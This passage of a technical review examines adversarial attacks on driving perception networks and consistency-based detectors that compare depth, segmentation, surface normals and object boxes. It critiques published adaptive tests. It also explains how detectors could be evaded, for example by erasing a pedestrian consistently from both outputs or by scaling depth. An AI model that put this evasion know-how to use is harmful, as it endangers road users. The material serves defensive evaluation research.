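On Cityscapes, the selective attack with a perturbation of only 2/255 cuts segmentation mIoU to 25.4% or multiplies the disparity error by 4.4, depending on which task it targets. The root mean square of such a perturbation is at most 2 grey levels, and at that strength the edge detector misses most PGD images. The two results come from different networks, so they show only that selective damage is possible at strengths where the detector has so far done poorly.

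Guo and colleagues also attacked networks trained on perturbed images, the defence that Klingner and colleagues recommend against weak perturbations. At 8/255 on Cityscapes, the selective attacks reduced mIoU to 28.7% in these networks, compared with 10.0% in ordinary ones, and raised the disparity error to 122, compared with 1,008. The training therefore limits the damage, especially for disparity, but the attacks remain selective. The tables list the same clean accuracy for both kinds of network, which looks like an error because such training usually changes clean accuracy. If the values were copied from the ordinary networks, the claim that the other tasks kept their accuracy relies on the wrong baseline.

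In the title, "stealthy" means that the other tasks stay accurate. Guo and colleagues argue that this helps an attacker avoid an obvious failure of the whole system, and they mention a pedestrian missing from the segmentation while depth stays intact. But they did not test a consistency detector. Because such a detector compares the two outputs, an attack that ruins only one of them could be easier to detect than one that ruins both.

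An attacker may not need access to the target task's decoder. Zhe, Nagaike and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Hidden Tasks in Multi-Task Learning*, assume an attacker who has the shared encoder and can use the decoders of some tasks, but has neither the decoder nor any labelled data for the target task. On photographs of faces and clothes, their attack lowered accuracy on the target task and had limited effect on the others. The assumption is realistic for the many developers who use a public encoder without changing it. These were classification tasks with a single answer per image, and a driving network whose encoder has had further training would be a harder target. Still, keeping a depth decoder secret is weak protection if the encoder is public.

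### What the three scores should do

Klingner and colleagues did not test a selective attack, and Guo and colleagues did not test an edge detector, so the following prediction is based on the formulas. It separates the effect of wrong outputs from the effect of added texture.

If an attack makes the segmentation wrong all over the image but leaves the depth map intact, the false class boundaries match neither the photograph nor the depth map. The segmentation–image and segmentation–depth scores should therefore both fall, while the image–depth score should change only through changes in texture. Two low scores are enough for an alarm, so the detector should do well against this attack.

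When the whole depth map is wrong, the predicted effect on the detector's scores depends on the kind of error. False or missing edges lower the image–depth and segmentation–depth scores. An error only in scale lowers neither, because the detector divides out the scale. The average disparity error of 1,008 doesn't separate these kinds of error, so a selective attack could produce a very large average error and still leave most depth edges in place.

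A single missing pedestrian is much harder to detect, for the same reason as the erased car. An adult 13 m ahead of the KITTI camera is about 20 pixels wide and 50 high in an image of 192 by 640 pixels. If an attack removes the pedestrian from the segmentation but not from the depth map, the comparison changes mainly at 1,400 of the image's 122,880 pixels, and the average score can drop by only 0.011. The spread of the clean scores is unknown, but if their standard deviation were 0.05, and the threshold were set to flag 5% of clean images, this drop would raise the share of images flagged to about 8%. The detector would nearly always miss the attack, unless added texture triggered it.

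| Error in the outputs | Segmentation–image | Image–depth | Segmentation–depth | Predicted alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation wrong everywhere | falls | texture only | falls | likely |
| Depth edges wrong everywhere | texture only | falls | falls | likely |
| All depths 30% too large | texture only | texture only | unchanged | only from texture |
| Pedestrian missing from segmentation | falls by up to 0.011 | texture only | falls by up to 0.011 | unlikely |
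| Pedestrian missing from depth map | texture only | falls by up to 0.011 | falls by up to 0.011 | unlikely |
| Pedestrian missing from both | falls by up to 0.011 | falls by up to 0.011 | almost unchanged | unlikely |

Comparing patches would help with a pedestrian missing from one output, just as with the erased car. It would not help if the pedestrian were missing from both, because the depth map and the segmentation would then match. Only the photograph would still show the pedestrian, but it also contains many edges that neither output should reproduce, so an edge missing from both is not enough to reveal an attack. If the planner looks for obstacles in both outputs, an attacker would have to erase the pedestrian from both.

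Moving an object instead of erasing it might even improve the scores. Zhang and colleagues attacked the predicted depth of chosen cars, pedestrians and riders in KITTI images while trying to preserve the depth elsewhere. They report errors of three to four times the correct distance, for example 80 m instead of 20 m. If a car really is 20 m away and the building behind it is 30 m away, inverse depth jumps by

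1/20 − 1/30 = 0.017

at the car's side. After the attack the jump is

1/30 − 1/80 = 0.021

The car now appears behind the building, but the detector uses absolute differences, so it registers only a slightly stronger edge in the same place. The effect is larger at the tyres, where a correct depth map has almost no edge to match the one in the segmentation. The false depth map adds a jump there, so it matches the segmentation better. In this example, an error of 60 m could raise the segmentation–depth score.

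Running selective attacks against the published detector and recording the three scores separately can test all of this. If damaged outputs trigger the alarm, an attack on segmentation should lower the two scores that involve segmentation far more than the image–depth score. If texture triggers it, the image–depth score should also fall, and the segmentation–depth score might barely change.

### Testing against an attacker who knows the detector

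An adaptive attack tries to cause an error and avoid the alarm at the same time. Klingner and colleagues deserve some credit for attempting one, since many designers of detectors have not. They took the joint attack and also rewarded it for keeping the edges consistent, as measured by the edge-consistency loss from training. They tried two weights for this reward:

| Images | Weight of the consistency term | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | Average |
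|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 0 (joint attack) | 6 | 6 | 26 | 74 | 98 | 93 | 51 |
| KITTI | 0.01 | 5 | 7 | 28 | 76 | 99 | 93 | 51 |
| KITTI | 1 | 5 | 8 | 28 | 77 | 96 | 94 | 51 |
| Cityscapes | 0 (joint attack) | 9 | 39 | 84 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 72 |
| Cityscapes | 0.01 | 9 | 36 | 85 | 99 | 100 | 99 | 71 |
| Cityscapes | 1 | 11 | 38 | 83 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 72 |

The detection rates barely change. Klingner and colleagues suggest that damaging the outputs and keeping the edges consistent are conflicting goals, and they cite theoretical work in which attacks get harder as tasks are added. From this they conclude that the detector "cannot be fooled even if the attacker has white box knowledge". They are more careful in their closing section, where they say only that such an attacker cannot easily fool it.

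The paper's own results rule out the stronger wording of the claim. At strength 2 on KITTI, the detector misses 94% of images from the joint attack, which isn't designed to evade it. The claim could hold only for stronger perturbations, and there it depends on whether the adaptive attack was a good test of the detector.

The consistency term may have been too weak to influence the perturbation. Its weight was 1, but the consistency loss can only range from 0 to 2, and a realistic improvement might be 0.1. By comparison, a single pixel whose correct class gets a probability of 0.01% adds 9.2 to an ordinary segmentation loss before averaging. This isn't proof, because the size of a loss doesn't determine the size of its gradient. But if the term had no influence, the detection rates would look just like those in the table. Testing a wider range of weights, or reporting the consistency loss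 of the attacked images, would have shown whether the term ever had an effect.

The attack also optimised a poor substitute for the detector's score. It used the training loss because the score has no usable gradient, but the two can move in opposite directions. In the earlier example row, shrinking the depth edge improved the training loss but lowered the detector's segmentation–depth score. An attack could therefore succeed perfectly on the training loss while becoming easier to detect.

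The attack tries to make both outputs as wrong as possible everywhere, which may well conflict with keeping their edges consistent. The experiment doesn't test a dangerous attacker with a narrower goal, such as making a road look empty where a pedestrian is standing. That false scene can be perfectly consistent, and changing the outputs conflicts much less with keeping edges consistent when almost all of the image stays correct.

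### What counts as a proper adaptive test

Researchers have fairly settled standards for such tests, mostly because so many earlier tests failed. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out that a defence is robust only if no attack gets past it. They therefore ask designers to assume an attacker who knows everything about the defence and to try seriously to break their own work. Existing attacks with default settings are not enough, because those settings were tuned against other defences. Carlini and colleagues concede that real attackers may have little financial motive to harm self-driving cars, but a test against a capable attacker also reveals rare failures that random testing would miss.

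Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences. Nearly all the designers had run adaptive tests, but Tramèr and colleagues still got past every defence with well-known techniques. They found that designers often reuse an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. They also warn against loss functions that do not represent the attacker's success, because an attack can then fail even if it optimises the loss perfectly. The training loss in Klingner and colleagues' test has this weakness. Tramèr and colleagues also note that an attack with a specific target is sometimes easier to set up than one that accepts any error.

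Later surveys treat this work as the standard. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) repeats its central advice that people should design adaptive attacks by hand for each defence. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) describes it as a set of guidelines to apply to any defence before release, and lists training on perturbed images among the few defences that keep any advantage under such tests.

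Klingner and colleagues did run a second attack that takes detectors into account. It is Orthogonal PGD, from Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*. An attacker who adds the two goals together with a fixed weight can easily overdo one of them, for example by producing an image that passes the detector comfortably but no longer fools the network. Orthogonal PGD is meant to avoid this. Bryniarski and colleagues tried it and a simpler variant on four detectors for image classifiers. They limited each value's change to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 2.6 grey levels, and counted an attack as successful only if the classifier gave the wrong answer the attacker wanted and the detector, set to 5% false alarms, stayed silent:

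| Detector | Success rate in the original tests | Orthogonal PGD | Simpler variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | at most 13% | 37% | 83% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector | at most 9% | 93% | 91% |
| Steganalysis | 3% | 99% | not tested |

Orthogonal PGD evaded the edge detector no better than ordinary PGD on the segmentation. The average detection rate for Orthogonal PGD was 50% on KITTI and 73% on Cityscapes, compared with 50% and 72% for ordinary PGD. Klingner and colleagues take this as strong support for the detector, because Orthogonal PGD had broken several good detectors.

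It could equally mean that the attack never optimized against this detector. Orthogonal PGD needs a gradient from the detector, and the edge detector's score doesn't provide one. Klingner and colleagues write that the attack implicitly tries to fool their detector, but they do not name the function that stood in for the score. The attack also has to determine at each step whether the network is already wrong. This is simple for a classifier with one answer, but a segmentation has 122,880 answers per image, so the attack needs a rule for how many wrong pixels count as success. Klingner and colleagues report only that they used the standard settings from the original publications.

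Against Dense Layer Analysis, Orthogonal PGD succeeded on 37% of images and its simpler variant on 83%, so a designer who had tried only the first would have thought the detector far more robust than it is. Bryniarski and colleagues themselves discourage others from "blindly applying this attack" without understanding its design.

The steganalysis detector is the one in that group most similar to the edge detector, because both use differences between neighbouring pixels. Its calculation also has no usable gradient. Bryniarski and colleagues replaced the part that blocks the gradient with a smooth approximation, and the attack's success rate rose from 3% to 99%. Their version of the detector used a small neural network in place of the original classifier, so the figure isn't exact for the original design. The result still shows that a missing gradient makes a detector harder to test and is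 a poor reason to trust it.

This does not prove that the edge detector would fail. Comparing whole output maps with a photograph could be harder to evade than checking a single class label, and an attacker who has to avoid adding texture has less freedom. The existing tests show only that two weights on a substitute loss and one borrowed attack with standard settings did not reduce detection.

A stronger test would count the images in which the output is dangerously wrong and the detector raises no alarm, as Bryniarski and colleagues do. Detection rates and average accuracy, reported separately, don't show how many images meet both conditions. In the test with a weight of 1, the detector missed 72% of the KITTI images at strength 4, but Klingner and colleagues do not report how many of those outputs were missing a car or a pedestrian.

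## Using surface normals, object boxes and separate networks

Depth and segmentation have little in common besides outlines, but most of an image lies inside surfaces such as the road, a wall or the back of a lorry. Each point on a surface has a surface normal, the direction the surface faces at that point. A network can predict normals directly from the photograph, and a program can compute them from a depth map, so a detector could compare the two. It could also check whether two separate networks find the same cars and pedestrians in the same places.

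### Normals from a depth map

If a surface faces the camera squarely, neighbouring pixels on it have the same depth. If it is tilted, the depth changes from each pixel to the next. *M2H* (2025), which describes a network that predicts several tasks from one image, converts these changes into a normal:

n = (−a, −b, 1) / √(a² + b² + 1)

Here a and b are the changes in depth between neighbouring pixels in the two image directions. Training then penalises

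1 − cos(angle between n and the predicted normal)

which is 0 when the two normals point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles.

The 1 in the first formula represents the distance between two neighbouring points on the surface, so a and b have to be measured relative to that distance. With a focal length of 370 pixels, about right for KITTI images 640 pixels wide, neighbouring points 10 m away are 10/370 = 0.027 m apart. On a wall turned by 45°, depth therefore changes by 0.027 m per pixel. Dividing this change by the 0.027 m distance gives a slope of 1 and the correct tilt of 45°. Without that division, the formula gives a tilt of only 1.5°.

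*Self-supervised Learning for Single View Depth and Surface Normal Estimation* (2019) avoids this problem by placing both pixels in three-dimensional space:

N(p) · ( D(q)·X(q) − D(p)·X(p) ) = 0

N(p) is the predicted normal at pixel p, q is a neighbouring pixel, D is the predicted depth, and X is the direction of each pixel's line of sight. The expression in brackets is the step along the surface between the points seen at p and q, which should be perpendicular to the normal.

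Suppose the back of a lorry is 10 m ahead and faces the camera squarely, and the network correctly predicts a normal of (0, 0, 1). A perturbation makes the predicted depth increase by 1 cm per pixel from left to right. The slope is 0.01/0.027 = 0.37, so the normal computed from depth is (−0.35, 0, 0.94). The angle between the two normals is 20°, its cosine is 0.94, and the penalty is 0.06.

A depth error of 1 cm at 10 m is only 0.1%, much smaller than the usual error in depth predictions. If random errors make two neighbouring depths differ by 1 cm, the computed normal is wrong by 20°, and a difference of 10 cm makes it wrong by 75°. Comparing pixels ten apart reduces the effect of a 1 cm error to about 2°, but more of the compared pixels then lie on different surfaces. *Occlusion-Aware Depth Estimation with Adaptive Normal Constraints* (Long, 2020) also warns that the Sobel operator, a common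 way of computing depth changes, is very sensitive to local noise and visibly distorts the normals.

*IronDepth* (2022) reports mean errors on NYUv2, a dataset of indoor scenes, of 28.8° for normals computed from the AdaBins network's depth maps and 14.9° for normals that a network predicted directly. If both figures cover the same pixels, the two sets of normals must differ by at least 13.9° on average, even without an attack. *Pano Popups* (2019) found that directly predicted normals are often still very good when the depth prediction is poor. A large angle between the two is therefore a useful warning of bad depth, but a difficult scene could cause it just as well as an attack.

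The comparison is least reliable at outlines, where the edge detector gets most of its useful information. At the outline of a car at 10 m in front of a building at 20 m, the formula connects points on the two objects and produces a normal for a surface that doesn't exist, almost at right angles to the line of sight. *D2NT* (2023) reduces this problem by computing depth changes mainly from the smoother side of each pixel. A detector could also leave out a band around every outline and use normals only inside surfaces.

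Comparing surface normals can miss a large error in distance. *Surface Normals in the Wild* (2017) points out that on steeply slanted surfaces, a small change in the normal corresponds to a disproportionately large change in depth. The road ahead of a car is such a surface. If the camera is 1.65 m above a flat road and the depth map makes the road slope down by 1°, a point 20 m ahead appears to be 25 m away. The normals then differ by only 1°, far less than the ordinary disagreement of 14° or more.

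Normals don't reveal errors of scale either. Multiplying every depth in the equation above by the same factor still gives 0. Similarly, an attack that multiplies all of a car's depths by four changes the normals only at the car's outline.

An arXiv search found no attack detector for driving that uses surface normals. The selective attacks on depth by Guo and colleagues would be a good first test of such a detector, because they made the predicted normals slightly more accurate.

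### Consistency energy

In *Robust Learning Through Cross-Task Consistency*, Zamir, Sax and colleagues (2020) developed a more general score that works with any set of related tasks. Their system predicts normals directly from the photograph. It also predicts depth and uses a second network to convert the depth map into normals, and it can do the same with other predictions, such as shading or curvature. If all the predictions are right, every route should give the same normals. The conversion networks learn from data, so they don't need a hand-written formula like the one for depth and normals.

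For an image x and a chosen task k, the consistency energy is

Energyₖ(x) = 1/(n − 1) · Σᵢ ( |fᵢₖ(fᵢ(x)) − fₖ(x)| − μᵢ ) / σᵢ

The sum runs over the other n − 1 tasks. fₖ(x) is the direct prediction, fᵢ(x) is the prediction for another task, and fᵢₖ converts that prediction to task k. μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of the difference over a dataset.

For example, suppose the normals obtained through depth differ from the direct ones by 14° on average, with a standard deviation of 4°, and those obtained through shading by 10°, with a standard deviation of 5°. If a new image gives differences of 22° and 10°, the two terms are 2 and 0 and the energy is 1. Subtracting μᵢ keeps tasks that always disagree somewhat from raising the energy of an ordinary image.

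Averaging makes the energy less sensitive to an attack on one of the other tasks. If an attack damages only depth and raises its term by 4, the energy rises by 2 when it averages over two other tasks, but by only 0.5 when it averages over eight. Damage to the direct prediction of normals affects every term, so a detector should compute a separate energy for each output that the car relies on.

On test images from Taskonomy, a collection of about 4 million indoor photographs, the energy had a correlation of 0.67 with the true error, so it accounts for about 45% of the variation in error (0.67²). This is useful for a score computed without the correct answers, but many bad predictions still have an ordinary energy.

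Zamir and colleagues also tested whether the energy could identify images unlike the training data. They reported an AUC of 0.95 for distinguishing Taskonomy images from outdoor driving scenes in ApolloScape and frames from the video game Doom, though the abstract of the conference version gives 0.99. A method designed to detect unusual images scored 0.51, little better than chance.

Detecting these driving images is much easier than detecting an attack on a car, because the system learned from indoor scenes, which look very different from streets. A perturbed street photograph looks almost exactly like the clean one. The energy also rises when Zamir and colleagues blur or compress the images, so a dirty lens might set off an alarm. Such an alarm could still be useful, since blur also made the predictions less accurate, but it would not be evidence of an attack. Zamir and colleagues did not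 test adversarial perturbations, but suggest doing so in future work.

Their experiments show that sharing an encoder isn't enough to make predictions agree. An ordinary multi-task network had a much higher energy than networks trained for consistency. On Taskonomy, consistency training nearly halved the error in depth inferred from the predicted normals, from 8.17 to 4.32, but the error of the normals themselves rose slightly, from 5.95 to 6.08. Training can therefore greatly reduce disagreement on clean images without making the direct prediction more accurate.

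### Matching boxes with masks

Chen and colleagues compare object detection with instance segmentation. Object detection draws a labelled box around each object, while instance segmentation gives each object its own label and a mask of the pixels it covers. Two overlapping cars get separate masks, so they don't cause the mismatch they would cause with semantic segmentation.

The detector puts a box around each mask and compares it with the boxes from the other network. Two boxes match if they have the same label and their IoU is above a threshold such as 50%. Let M be the number of matches, N_det the number of detected boxes and N_seg the number of masks. The score is the harmonic mean of the two shares that match:

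C_det = M / N_det

C_seg = M / N_seg

C = 2 · C_det · C_seg / (C_det + C_seg) = 2M / (N_det + N_seg)

For an image with 10 boxes, 8 masks and 6 matches, C_det is 0.6, C_seg is 0.75 and C is 12/18, or 0.67.

The calculation doesn't use the photograph itself, so added texture can lower this score only by changing what the networks predict. This is an important advantage over the edge detector. Random noise that leaves the predictions intact should not trigger the detector, though Chen and colleagues do not report testing this.

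Chen and colleagues also argue that the score works for local perturbations, because any inconsistent output lowers it. But in a busy street, one missing object lowers it very little. If both networks find the same 10 objects and an attack erases one pedestrian from the boxes, the score falls from 1 to 18/19, or about 0.95. They mention 0.75 as an example of a threshold high enough to cause false alarms. Even with that threshold, an attacker could erase four of the 10 boxes undetected, since the score would be 12/16, which is exactly 0.75 and not below it.

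The score has the opposite problem on an almost empty road. If one network finds a single distant car and the other finds nothing, C is 0, even though the car and the attack may both be unimportant. If neither network finds anything, the formula divides by zero, so the builder has to choose a rule for that case. The counts also depend on the confidence cut-off for accepting a box as a detection, which Chen and colleagues do not give. Checking each large, nearby object separately would be better for finding a missing pedestrian than scoring the whole image.

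### Why similar backbones detected best

The main experiment used six object detection models and five instance segmentation models, which gives 30 pairs with one model of each type. The 11 models are separate networks adapted to BDD100K, a driving dataset with varied places and weather. Chen and colleagues attacked each model in turn on the same 1,000 clean images, using 40 rounds of PGD at 16/255, which produced 11 perturbed copies of the set. Every pair had an AUC above 0.85, most were above 0.95, and the best reached 0.999.

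At this strength, PGD destroys the target almost completely. The accuracy measure is mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards a model for finding objects without adding false ones. For one detector, a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone, mAP fell as follows:

| Strength (out of 255) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mAP | 30.2 | 28.4 | 25.4 | 18.7 | 4.2 | 0.18 |

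The AUC also falls at lower perturbation strengths. At 4/255 the model has already lost 38% of its accuracy, so a builder should check the results at that strength before relying on the AUC of 0.999. The edge detector, too, catches nearly all images perturbed by strong PGD.

The best pairs were those with similar designs, such as Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN, both with ResNet backbones. A backbone is the part of a network that extracts features from the image, much like the encoder in a multi-task network. This result is surprising because a perturbation computed for one model usually transfers to a similar one, and two models that fail together might be expected to agree. The table shows mAP for four of the models under attacks on each:

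| Model attacked | Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 (boxes) | RetinaNet, PVT (boxes) | Mask R-CNN, ResNet-50 (masks) | Mask2Former, Swin-T (masks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2 | 29.8 | 19.8 | 21.0 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.18 | 12.8 | 1.5 | 9.4 |
| RetinaNet | 11.8 | 0.04 | 7.1 | 9.7 |
| Mask R-CNN | 8.8 | 18.2 | 0.01 | 9.7 |
| Mask2Former | 24.7 | 24.8 | 13.4 | 2.8 |

PVT and Swin-T are transformer backbones, which differ considerably from ResNet. The attack on Faster R-CNN also removes nearly all of Mask R-CNN's accuracy, but Mask2Former keeps almost half of its accuracy.

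Chen and colleagues explain that the attack transfers but produces different false objects in each model. When the attack targets Faster R-CNN, that model detects many more objects than Mask R-CNN, especially riders and motorcycles. The false objects differ in number, label and size, so few match, and the score can fall to 0.

This explains why transfer doesn't prevent detection, but not why it should help. If one model's objects are all false and the other's are all correct, there are no matches either. For example, an attack on Mask R-CNN leaves RetinaNet with 18.2 of its 29.8 points, yet the average consistency score between the two drops from 0.91 to 0.06. Transfer might still help a little, because a damaged model can keep some correct boxes, and these match the other model's boxes unless that model is damaged too.

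Two other differences probably contribute to the result. Similar models agree better on clean images, which leaves more room for the score to fall, whereas Mask2Former predicts many objects even on clean images. Mask2Former was also harder to attack, keeping an mAP of 2.8 when it was the target, and Chen and colleagues found attacks on it particularly hard to detect when it was paired with Faster R-CNN. The ranking could therefore reflect Mask2Former's weaknesses more than a general advantage of similar backbones.

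Using different backbones makes it more likely that the car still has a model worth trusting after an alarm, although the alarm doesn't identify which one. If an attack on Faster R-CNN sets off the alarm, a partner with the same type of backbone has an mAP of 1.5 and is useless for driving, while Mask2Former, which has a different type, still has 9.4. When Mask2Former is the target, Faster R-CNN's mAP falls from 30.2 to 24.7.

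The experiment also doesn't show that a shared encoder is best, because the similar models had the same type of backbone but separate weights. In a true multi-task network, both decoders receive the same damaged features, so their false objects might match more often. Chen and colleagues leave open whether their advice about backbones applies to other combinations of tasks, such as depth and segmentation.

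### Attacks on both models

Chen and colleagues then attacked both models at once. Their joint attack maximises the sum of the two models' losses. Their adaptive attack also rewards agreement:

L = β · L_con + (1 − β) · (L_det + L_seg)

L_con measures how similar the two models' candidate objects are before each model removes duplicates, and β sets the weight of this agreement. The average results were:

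| Images | Consistency score | mAP, boxes | mAP, masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.91 | 29.8 | 19.8 |
| Attack on boxes | 0.10 | 0.04 | 7.1 |
| Attack on masks | 0.06 | 18.2 | 0.01 |
| Attack on both (joint) | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.37 |
| Attack on both, rewarding agreement (adaptive) | 0.52 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

The clean accuracies show that the pair is RetinaNet with a PVT backbone and Mask R-CNN with ResNet-50. The four accuracies under single-model attacks also match the transfer results for these two models exactly. The two models have different backbones and are not one of the best-performing pairs, which have similar designs, so it is unknown how well the best pairs resist an adaptive attack. Those pairs might be easier to fool, because a single perturbation already affects both models strongly and similar models may be easier to push towards the same false objects.

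The score under the joint attack is more than three times the score under attacks on a single model, although the joint attack doesn't try to make the outputs agree. The adaptive attack raises the score further, to more than half of its clean value, while still destroying both outputs. This test is more convincing than the one for the edge detector, in which the consistency term had no visible effect, because the score rises steadily with β and the attack is therefore clearly optimizing the right quantity.

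At β = 0.995, the highest weight reported, the AUC was still 0.95. Chen and colleagues count this as success, although they say the loss design could be improved. If clean and perturbed scores followed bell curves of equal width, the detector would catch only about 75% of these attacks at a 5% false alarm rate. At an AUC of 0.85, the lowest among the 30 pairs, it would catch about 43%. The real curves may have a different shape, so anyone building a detector would need the measured rates.

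Like the attack against the edge detector, this adaptive attack tries to ruin both outputs everywhere. Chen and colleagues did not test an attack that erases a single object from both outputs. In a scene with 10 objects, erasing one pedestrian from both the boxes and the masks would leave nine matching pairs and a score of 1.

### The 99.9% detection rate and the stop sign

Chen and colleagues report that their best pair detects 99.9% of attacks, but they give neither the threshold nor the false-alarm rate. Without the false-alarm rate, the figure is hard to interpret, because a detector that flags every image also detects every attack. They may also have confused two measures, since 99.9% is an AUC in the abstract and a detection rate in the conclusion. A detector with an AUC of 0.999 probably does achieve a high detection rate with few false alarms, at least for this strong attack.

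The 99.9% appears in a comparison with RobustDet, a method that changes a detector's convolution layers to make it more robust. Chen and colleagues added it to Faster R-CNN and report a detection rate of only 19%. But RobustDet doesn't raise alarms, and Chen and colleagues counted an attack as detected if the modified network's boxes still matched the correct answers well enough. The 19% is therefore the share of attacked images on which the network still worked, while the 99.9% is the share on which an alarm went off, whether or not the attacked network produced anything useful.

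RobustDet raised mAP under attack from 0.18 to 6.2 but lowered it on clean images from 30.2 to 19.8. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that better training settings might improve both results. Their pair of models was smaller than RobustDet (350 MB compared with 643 MB) and faster (20 images a second compared with 11). A car could still use both methods, since the pair warns of an attack and RobustDet limits the damage.

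The only physical test used a printed stop sign with a pattern computed to fool the object detector. A test car with a front camera approached it from 50 m away. The sign fooled the object detector at 25 m and 20 m, but the segmentation model still recognised it, and the consistency detector logged an alarm. This shows that the method can work with a real camera on a vehicle's own processor. However, this was a single trial with an attack aimed at one model, and there is no count of false alarms on ordinary drives. If the sign was one of only a few objects in view, the object detector's failure to detect it would also have lowered the score much more than on a crowded street.

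### Choosing a pair

The two outputs need to describe some property of the scene that both networks usually get right. For depth and segmentation this is the position of outlines, for depth and normals it is the slope of surfaces, and for boxes and masks it is the position and class of objects. An attack that changes none of these can't lower the score:

| Pair | Where clean predictions often disagree | Errors the comparison misses |
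|---|---|---|
| Depth and segmentation | kerbs, overlapping cars, blurred outlines | wrong scale; some wrong labels; most errors in one small object |
| Depth and normals | outlines, noisy depth | wrong scale of the scene or of one object; small errors of slope; all wrong labels |
| Boxes and masks | objects that only one network finds, such as distant ones | all depth errors; road and pavement confused; an object missing from both; often one missing object on a busy street |

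Disagreement on clean images forces the builder to lower the threshold, so an attack must do more damage before it sets off an alarm. How much the disagreement varies between clean images matters more than its average. A pair of normals that always differed by 14° on clean images would make a good detector, because even 20° would be suspicious. If the difference ranged from 5° to 30°, 20° would be unremarkable. A builder should therefore compare pairs by their detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate, as Klingner and colleagues do, and use the same images and attacks for each pair.

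Separate networks can also be trained to give consistent outputs. *Taskology* (2020) trained one network for depth and another for normals, and penalised differences between the predicted normals and those computed from depth. The correct normals came from simulated rooms, and training on real photographs needed no labels for normals. A similar approach might work for streets, where normals are difficult to measure but simulators can supply them. However, such training might make the networks more alike, so a builder should check whether attacks on one transfer more easily to the other.

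All three pairs can miss the attack by Zhang and colleagues that moves a car from 20 m to 80 m in the depth map. The car's outline can stay in place, its surfaces can keep their slope, and its box and mask don't depend on depth. Comparing the box's height with the depth could detect the attack. With a focal length of 370 pixels, a car 1.5 m high is about 28 pixels high at 20 m and 7 at 80 m. If the box is 28 pixels high but the depth map puts the car at 80 m, the car would have to be 6 m high. Real cars vary in height, so this check could catch a fourfold error in distance but not one of 10%.

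## Why agreement between tasks should reveal a perturbation

FGSM and PGD alter an image to raise a network's loss, and neither is designed to make a depth map contradict a segmentation. Consistency detectors still catch many of these attacks, and there are four possible reasons. The errors may break constraints that correct depth and segmentation outputs satisfy together. Corrupting the outputs of several tasks may be harder than corrupting one. One task's output may stay correct, so that an error in the other shows up as a disagreement. Or the detector may mostly respond to the noise added to the image. All four could be partly true, but each implies that a detector would miss different attacks.

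### Constraints that correct outputs share

A correct depth map and a correct segmentation describe the same street, so the edges of a car are usually in the same place in both. Very few of the possible pairs of outputs match this way. Suppose that, in an image 640 pixels wide, an attack independently moves the side of a car to a random column in each output. The two columns will be within one pixel of each other about 0.5% of the time. If the attack does this to five boundaries, the chance that all five match is less than one in 100 billion.

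Disagreement between tasks reveals a perturbation only if nobody chose the errors to satisfy the constraints between them. A network's ordinary mistakes aren't chosen that way, which is presumably why the consistency energy of Zamir and colleagues rises with the true error. The errors from plain FGSM and PGD aren't either, because the loss compares each output with its own correct answer and doesn't measure how the outputs relate to each other. But an attacker who wants the road to look empty can aim for errors that satisfy the constraints, because the depth and segmentation of an empty road are as consistent as those of a road with a pedestrian on it. A few errors, such as a wrong scale, satisfy the constraints without anyone planning it.

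The calculation also assumes that the two errors are independent. In a network with one encoder, both decoders use the same damaged features, so one false edge there could produce a false boundary at the same place in both outputs.

The best evidence for shared constraints comes from Chen and colleagues, whose detector compares only boxes and masks. Attacking both models without trying to preserve agreement sharply reduced the average agreement score. When the attack also rewarded agreement, the drop was about a third smaller.

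For the edge detector, Klingner and colleagues show one perturbed street scene in which the depth and segmentation edges clearly match less well than before the perturbation. They do not report segmentation–depth scores for attacked images in general.

### The theorem on attacking several tasks

*Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness* (Mao, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) gives a mathematical reason to think that attacking several tasks is harder than attacking one. Klingner and colleagues cite it to explain why their adaptive attack failed.

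The theorem defines a network's vulnerability as the largest change in loss that a perturbation of length r or less can cause, averaged over images. For a tiny r, the loss changes almost linearly, so the attacker raises it most by moving the image along the gradient. The increase is about r times the gradient's length, so the vulnerability is roughly proportional to the gradient's average length.

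With M tasks, Mao and colleagues take the average of the losses. If gᵢ is the gradient of task i's loss with respect to the image, the joint gradient is

R = (1/M) · (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_M)

and its average squared length is

E‖R‖² = (1/M²) · ( Σᵢ E‖gᵢ‖² + 2 · Σ E[gᵢ · gⱼ] )

where the second sum runs over all pairs of different tasks. Suppose every gradient has the same average squared length σ² and every pair has the same correlation ρ. The bracket is then Mσ² + M(M − 1)ρσ², and the vulnerability relative to a single task is

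√( (1 + (M − 1)ρ) / M )

For two tasks this is √((1 + ρ)/2):

| Correlation between gradients | Relative vulnerability, 2 tasks | Relative vulnerability, 10 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The 0.71 is the cosine of 45°. If two gradients of equal length are at right angles, the best direction for attacking both tasks lies halfway between them, at 45° to each. A step in that direction raises each loss only 71% as much as a step of the same size along that task's own gradient. To raise both losses by the full amount, the attacker needs a perturbation 1.41 times as large, for example strength 5.7 instead of 4.

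Correlation between tasks limits the benefit. Mao and colleagues point out that an infinite number of uncorrelated tasks would be impossible to fool all at once. But at a correlation of 0.5, an infinite number of tasks would reduce the relative vulnerability only to 0.71, the same as two uncorrelated tasks.

### What the theorem assumes

The linear approximation holds only for tiny perturbations. Strengths of 8 or 16 grey levels are too large for it, and PGD recalculates the gradient at every step because the gradient changes from one step to the next.

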